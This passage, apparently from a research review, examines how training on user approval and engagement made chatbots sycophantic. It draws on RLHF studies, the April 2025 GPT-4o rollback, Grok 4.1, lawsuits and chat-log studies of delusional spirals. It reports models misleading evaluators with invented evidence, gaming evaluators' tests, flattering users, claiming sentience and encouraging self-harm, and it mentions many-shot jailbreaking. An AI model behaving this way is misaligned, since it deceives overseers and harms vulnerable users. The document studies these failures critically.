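Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. Models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people much less.

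Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems that weaken this evidence when they tried to build on it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code for the reading task cut the stories so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. The trained model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so it could reward little besides persuasive argument. In the programming task, the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

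Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the language model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but perhaps not all of the original result. They did not repeat the other two cases or the tests with people.

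The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and did not mention these limits. Its results still support the narrower finding that training on a judge's approval can produce answers that fool people more often when neither the model nor the judge can tell which answer is right. Requests for advice can be like this. In the café example, neither the assistant nor the user knows whether the café will succeed.

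Carroll worked on both the critique and the simulated-user experiment, so the critique does not dismiss the risk altogether. It accepts that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and treats feedback from users and feedback from paid evaluators as different cases.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for personal advice. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

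This seems to conflict with what Blank and colleagues found, which was that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers far more often after preference training. In Yang and colleagues' test, the rate at which it did so rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test raised objections in four increasingly forceful steps, which may be why the rate was already so high before preference training. Both teams found that Tülu 3 gave up correct answers slightly less often after the same stage.

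A developer who looks for sycophancy only in the preference data will miss much of it. But these models were not trained on thumbs-ups from a live product, so the result does not establish what happens when a company adds that feedback to training.

### Chai's companion chatbots

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 the company published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, one of the few reports of live tests in which a company openly optimised for engagement. The team inferred engagement from users' behaviour instead of asking for ratings. They treated a reply as good if the user kept talking afterwards, or did not press the button that generates a different reply. The team trained a small reward model to predict these events, and for each message the chatbot drafted four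 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-N with N equal to four, left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

The team gave separate groups of about 10,000 new users chatbots with different reward models, and compared them over thirty days with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies the user regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
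|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about ±4.5 points. Predicting whether the user would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so the best replies on one measure of engagement may not be the best on another. Increasing the optimisation pressure by going from four drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by another 14%, though the paper, which reads like an unfinished draft, has an "X" where the margin of error should be.

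These outcomes all measure engagement, and the trial shows that such optimisation increases it. The trial does not show that the optimisation does harm, because Chai did not report whether its chatbots became more flattering, less truthful or worse for the people using them. Users may have come back because the conversation was better.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives some idea of what a reward for longer conversations might favour. In the real chat logs it analysed, the rest of a conversation tended to last more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. If chatbot replies with these features keep people talking longer than other replies to the same message would, a reward for length will favour them. The logs cannot establish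 this, because users who are already attached to a chatbot may both invite such replies and stay longer anyway.

In March 2023 the news site Vice reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues thought the chatbot's published messages resembled those of models they had trained themselves. They suggested that training for engagement could have produced the chatbot's messages, but nobody has shown that it did.

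### What Meta's users rewarded

Meta's experiment with heart emojis provides better evidence about side effects because Han and colleagues compared the replies as well as the clicks. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% with the smaller weight on the heart prediction and 16% with the larger one. Replies did not get longer, which rules out a common way of gaming a reward model.

The most obvious distortion was that the assistant said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. With the larger weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as before. In one example from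 the paper, a user is having a bad day, and the original reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply drops that question, adds that tough times are temporary and starts to list places to find help.

Chai's reward model made conversations longer, whereas Meta's made them shorter. Approval and engagement are therefore separate proxies, and a company that trains on one cannot assume it will get the other. Han and colleagues suspect that the assistant's frequent goodbyes please users at the time but lead them to use it less in the long run.

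Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users often want a warm reply but there is rarely a right answer to check it against. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it offered little protection against falsehood. The experiment showed a change in tone and a loss of helpfulness, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the assistant agreed more often with users' mistakes.

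The evidence for the 28% increase in hearts is stronger than the evidence for the 9.7% increase. Because hearts are so rare, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from less than 1% to about 19% for the smaller increase and from about 19% to 37% for the larger. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because both intervals were calculated as if every message were independent, and messages from the same person are not.

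*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble with later production chatbots, whose developers trained models to predict thumbs-ups and whether a user would continue. The predictions agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model when comparing versions of the chatbot, but the developers judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the signal favoured flattery. They also tended to reward the full answer that followed a clarifying question, but not the question itself, which taught the model to prefer giving long answers over asking questions. After a failed experiment, the team kept the predictions only as additional scores for ranking drafts. This still applies some optimisation pressure, but the chatbot no longer trains directly against them.

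## How did a ChatGPT update become sycophantic in April 2025?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, because the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubt. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. It then chose this version partly because users in a live test liked it.

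Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its own explanation on 2 May, a week after the release. That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller history based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

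### Many small changes in one update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. The April changes included fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Engineers built many versions in slightly different ways, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

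The new reward for thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs was one of these changes. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not explained what the primary reward measured or how much weight each reward had.

A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can together make an assistant more sycophantic. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 1 higher than corrections. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, corrections score 0.2 higher overall. Two changes to the recipe then each shift ten percentage points of weight to the thumbs reward. After one change, corrections still score 0.05 higher. After both, agreement scores 0.1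 higher. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time and β is 4, as in one version of the muscle example, the trained assistant agrees 16% of the time with neither change, 26% with one and 39% with both. Either change alone leaves the assistant less sycophantic than its base policy, so a team testing them one at a time might approve both.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI A/B tested the surviving candidates, and a version that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. OpenAI has not published figures for HH's advantage in user preference or daily return.

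Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". One member said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a milder warning. It says some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a formal finding.

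The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

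The selection process therefore resembled best-of-N, except that it chose among whole models instead of drafts. If flattery made users prefer a model or return to it more often, the process favoured the more flattering candidate, and no sycophancy score counted against it. Only staff impressions counted against it, and OpenAI set them aside because users had liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

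Four former US government technologists, in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), connect the release to a wider loosening of safety work. They cite a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have contributed, but more time on the existing tests would probably not have caught the problem, because those tests did not measure sycophancy.

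### The rollback restored another sycophantic version

Users began complaining at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Technologists at Georgetown Law also collected more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who described stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

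OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored GG, an update from late March, and described it as having "more balanced responses". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained publicly that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those included GG. The company kept GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

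The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a weaker form in place. HH had been available for only a few days, while GG was the default for hundreds of millions of people. The first signs of trouble came in March, before HH, when Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

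The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are a reason to investigate, but they cannot establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway. HH alone also cannot explain a problem that continued through the spring and summer.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said that some updates would first go to volunteers for an "alpha" test, and that release notes would describe known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, though prolonged flattery can distort it too.

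In July 2025, technologists at Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. They also asked who had approved the update, what OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, and how the model had scored on the company's internal tests.

### How much did the thumbs data contribute?

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Days later, in a fuller account on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes, each of which "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

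To test that conclusion, OpenAI could train the same model with and without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same, and give both versions a sycophancy test. It has never published such a comparison, and several other changes could have contributed:

- OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.
- Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.
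- The other changes may have weakened the primary reward even without the thumbs data.

OpenAI made an emergency change to the system prompt, hoping to remove much of the problem quickly. The change does not show whether the sycophancy came from the old instructions or from training, because a new instruction can suppress behaviour from either source.

If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in April, that reward cannot explain why GG, the March version, was already sycophantic. The reward may not have been entirely new, though, because the company's first statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. User approval had also influenced training in another way. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, cites people involved in training GPT-4o. They said that researchers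 had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices.

That could explain GG, since Shapira and colleagues show how a modest preference for agreement can become a large change in behaviour. But nobody outside the company has measured whether these users preferred agreement to correction. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic through preference training that involved no user approval, so we can't identify the cause from the use of preference data alone.

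User approval helped get HH released, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that approval made HH sycophantic. OpenAI and its employees agree that users in the A/B test liked the update, that some staff had doubts, and that the company went with the users' preference. The claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data made HH sycophantic is plausible and fits Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, but it rests on OpenAI's early account of its own mistake.

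### A similar rise in Grok 4.1

The closest documented parallel comes from xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced a model that xAI had trained with reinforcement learning for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Because no program can check whether a reply has a pleasant personality, xAI used other AI models to judge the responses. It gave early builds to a growing share of users in the first two weeks of November 2025 and ran blind comparisons, in which the new model beat the previous one about 65% of the time.

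xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a technical summary published on the day of release, includes results from a sycophancy test devised at Anthropic. In a typical question, the user asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and wrongly guesses nitrogen. The older Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly.

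The rate therefore roughly tripled in a model that, like HH, did well in live comparisons. It rose even though xAI had specifically trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic. xAI says this training did reduce the behaviour, so the rise would presumably have been larger without it. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had a test for sycophancy, but it released the model despite the higher score. Such a test does not help much unless a bad result can delay a launch.

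This case differs from the GPT-4o case. The rewards came from AI judges, with no mention of thumbs-ups, and xAI did not publish results for versions trained with and without the personality rewards. The sycophancy test covers deference on facts, so it cannot show whether Grok 4.1 also praised bad plans. The "previous model" in the live comparisons may not have been the version of Grok used in that test. But xAI published before-and-after figures on a named test, which OpenAI has not done for HH.

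### GPT-5 and the demand for a warmer assistant

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. They found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

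Many users disliked the change and called GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to withdraw GPT-4o altogether but quickly restored it for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of them needed time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's "conversational style and warmth". In October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly", "candid" or "quirky".

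That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

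The memo is evidence of commercial pressure, but not that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic to reach the target, since an assistant can also gain users by becoming faster or more accurate. However, Turley complained about the model that had become less validating, and the proposed measure of success was again how many people came back.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. In 2020 she had studied how vulnerable people used Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, and found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and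 suicidal thoughts.

Wong's argument is reasonable for most products, and people do return to tools that help them. But HH is a counterexample, because it brought more people back each day and OpenAI still judged it bad enough to withdraw within days.

GPT-4o's supporters believed it had helped them. One told the Journal that it had helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them against its removal. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who sits on OpenAI's council on well-being, said the model's sycophancy "kept a lot of people glued to it". GPT-4o built emotional connections with users by mirroring and encouraging them, and this may have been the source of both the benefit and the harm.

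OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described users trying to make their own replacements as the date approached. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised assistants until 3 April, and outside developers could continue to build on it after that.

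The low share of users is weak evidence of how popular GPT-4o would have been as the default, because by then it was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and selected it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

### The lawsuits

In late January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 private lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and worsened users' mental health, in some cases contributing to deaths. They also say that GPT-4o was a defective product. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes this issue as common to the cases. In August the court was still deciding which lawyers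 would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

OpenAI denies responsibility in the best-known case, the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes a court filing in which the company called the death a tragedy but argued that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that Raine had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

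A separate case over two deaths is in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the Californian cases continued. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco, also on 14 October.

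The public record supports part of the states' argument about sycophancy. OpenAI used approval in training and counted return visits in HH's favour. The evidence of intent is much weaker, because the company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy and it withdrew HH within days, even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation. OpenAI will find it harder to defend keeping GG as the default for months after Altman had called recent updates too sycophantic. The coordinated cases will share discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and OpenAI's training records might show how much the thumbs data contributed.

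## How can a false belief grow over a long conversation?

Training can make an assistant more likely to agree, but a false belief can also grow during a conversation after training has ended. Suppose the user in the café example asks on Monday whether the idea could work, and the assistant calls it promising. On Tuesday the user writes that, since the café is going to succeed, they may as well take out a second loan. The assistant generates its next reply from the whole conversation, including its own praise from Monday. More praise would fit that conversation better than a warning, which would contradict the assistant's earlier message.

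A model's context window is the text it can process at once. Models pick up patterns in that text and continue them without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original ChatGPT could handle only about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out. Some models now take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and several assistants also store details about a user for later conversations. In-context learning can defeat safety training. Attackers have found that the more examples of forbidden behaviour they put into the context, the more likely the model is to produce it. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that a long run of delusional messages can have a similar effect, even though the user isn't trying to cause it.

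### Chatbot tendencies and user biases

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper argues that neither the chatbot's flaws nor the user's can explain the problem alone.

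On the chatbot's side, they list sycophancy, a tendency to back down when challenged, and a readiness to adapt to the user's style and play whatever role the conversation suggests. Chatbots also write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Users are prone to confirmation bias (reading evidence as support for what they already believe) and motivated reasoning (favouring comforting conclusions). They also tend to attribute understanding and feelings to anything that converses like a person.

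A false belief can grow when a user looks for confirmation and a sycophantic chatbot supplies it. Because the chatbot has adapted to the user, its reply can feel like the independent opinion of someone who knows them well, even though much of it comes from what they typed. The user then states the belief more firmly, which gives the chatbot a stronger version to agree with. An isolated user has fewer people around to interrupt this cycle.

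Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 short simulated conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another playing the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch, and a separate copy rated the paranoia of every message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user influenced the chatbot somewhat more strongly (0.52). But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to express varying degrees of paranoia and some of the chatbots to reinforce it. The simulation therefore shows that the loop is possible between two language models, but provides little evidence about people. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is.

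### How much should an affirmation count?

Someone can reason correctly from an assistant's replies and still end up badly wrong if they misjudge how readily it agrees. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that colleagues are plotting to get them fired, and the assistant agrees with the suspicion. By Bayes's rule, the user should multiply the odds that the suspicion is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the assistant would agree if the suspicion were true divided by the chance that it would agree if the suspicion were false.

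The user starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a suspicion is true, and assumes the assistant is three times as likely to affirm it if it is true. Each affirmation therefore triples the odds, and after five they are 243 to 99, a credence of 71%. In fact the assistant affirms 90% of true ideas and 80% of false ones, so each affirmation should multiply the odds by only 1.125. After five, the credence should have risen from 1% to about 1.8%.

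| Affirmations | User's credence | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 71% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 3.2% |

Even the correct column overstates the evidence, because it treats each affirmation as an independent judgement. If the assistant affirms the suspicion the second time mainly because its first affirmation is in the context, the second adds almost no evidence. A disagreement would be much more informative. This assistant disagrees with 10% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, so a single disagreement halves the odds that the suspicion is true, which more than cancels all five affirmations.

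Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this kind of reasoning to whole conversations. Their simulated user wants to know whether, for example, vaccines are safe, and begins undecided at 50%. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and is more likely to state whichever view they currently find more probable. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. It replies either impartially, by reporting one at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make evidence up.

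The user assumes every reply is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Once the reports for the false view outnumber those for the true one by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure of the false view. The arithmetic of the model implies that this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred if the chatbot is impartial. It happens in half of them if the chatbot is always sycophantic, because the reports then carry no information and the outcome depends on which opinion the user happened to voice first. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less harm, so the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies adds to the harm done by the falsehoods.

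This user is "ideal" only in their arithmetic. They have the wrong model of the chatbot, like the user who used a likelihood ratio of 3 when the correct one was 1.125. The result also depends on the user hearing from nobody else for 100 rounds, since outside evidence would tend to pull them back towards the truth. The starting point of 50% matters less. Chandra and colleagues report that more initial confidence in the truth lowers the rates of delusion but leaves the pattern the same.

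Chandra and colleagues then tested a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Such users reached false certainty much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to spot. The remaining effect has to be small, because a user whose model of the chatbot is right can be 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. They argue that even a small rate matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Real users may also do worse than the modelled user. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and continued to spiral even after he began to suspect his chatbot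 of sycophancy.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth also helped, but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to tell. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the false view 64% of the time, whereas a random pick would support it only 40% of the time. Selected facts misled wary users more than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

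### Chat logs from people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Stanford researchers studied the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, according to the users themselves or their families. One of the 19 died by suicide. Many participants came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

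The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviour such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. On a test sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Its agreement with people varied a great deal between codes, and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

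Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. Invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, appeared in about half the logs, as did discussions of AI sentience. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

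The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures sound worse than they are, because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Such summaries alone appear in 36.3% of chatbot messages.

Two researchers manually checked all the messages flagged as suicidal or violent. In the 69 messages where users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help 56% of the time and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. In the 82 messages where users expressed thoughts of violence against others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper reports that they encouraged it in a third of cases, but one passage gives the rate of encouragement as 17%, which may be the rate of discouragement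 given by mistake.

The study cannot show how often chatbots lead people into delusions, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. It also has no diagnoses and no comparison group. Chatbots may be just as flattering in equally long conversations that harm nobody.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) used chat logs from the same project to estimate who was influencing whom. Its statistical model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion based on earlier delusional messages, whose influence fades as the conversation continues. The model fitted the logs better when it allowed chatbots to influence users than when it assumed that chatbots only echoed them. Users had a strong but very brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence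 came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. We would expect this if the chatbot was continuing patterns in its context, and it is a good reason not to count the chatbot's repeated affirmations as independent evidence.

The analysis shows the order in which changes occurred, but doesn't establish that one caused another. For example, a developing manic episode could make a user's messages steadily more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. The measured effect was also small. Including the chatbot's influence on users improved the log-likelihood, the standard measure of fit, by only about 1%, and with about 390,000 messages, even a slight improvement is statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would be the best test but would be unethical.

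### Do long context and memory make models more sycophantic?

Researchers can safely experiment on the chatbot's half of the loop by giving a model the same question with and without a history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered each dilemma with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user was at fault.

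| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

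In three of the models, a brief profile had a much larger effect than the full history it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Length alone can also increase sycophancy. Conversations with nothing about the student in them raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

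*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and again found more sycophancy with memory. Much of the increase arose when the system extracted memories from the conversation, perhaps because a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the objections to it. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models tend to defer to stored memories of a user's strong beliefs, preferences tied to their identity, and claims to expertise. The test questions were objective and did not ask for the user's point of view, so the pressure to agree came only from the memories.

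For delusions, the effect of a long history depends heavily on the model. Nicholls and colleagues wrote one side of a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, playing a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. They then gave five models either none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test messages, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier overall and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly when the history was longer, and often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. This evidence comes from a single fictional conversation, but it shows that a long delusional history does not always make a model's replies riskier.

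*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from real conversations, each up to about 20 messages long, with 18 users who had experienced delusions. A range of old and new models wrote the chatbot's replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, they found that an extra 100 messages still raised romantic and other relationship-building behaviour by about 6 points and delusional content by about 4, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

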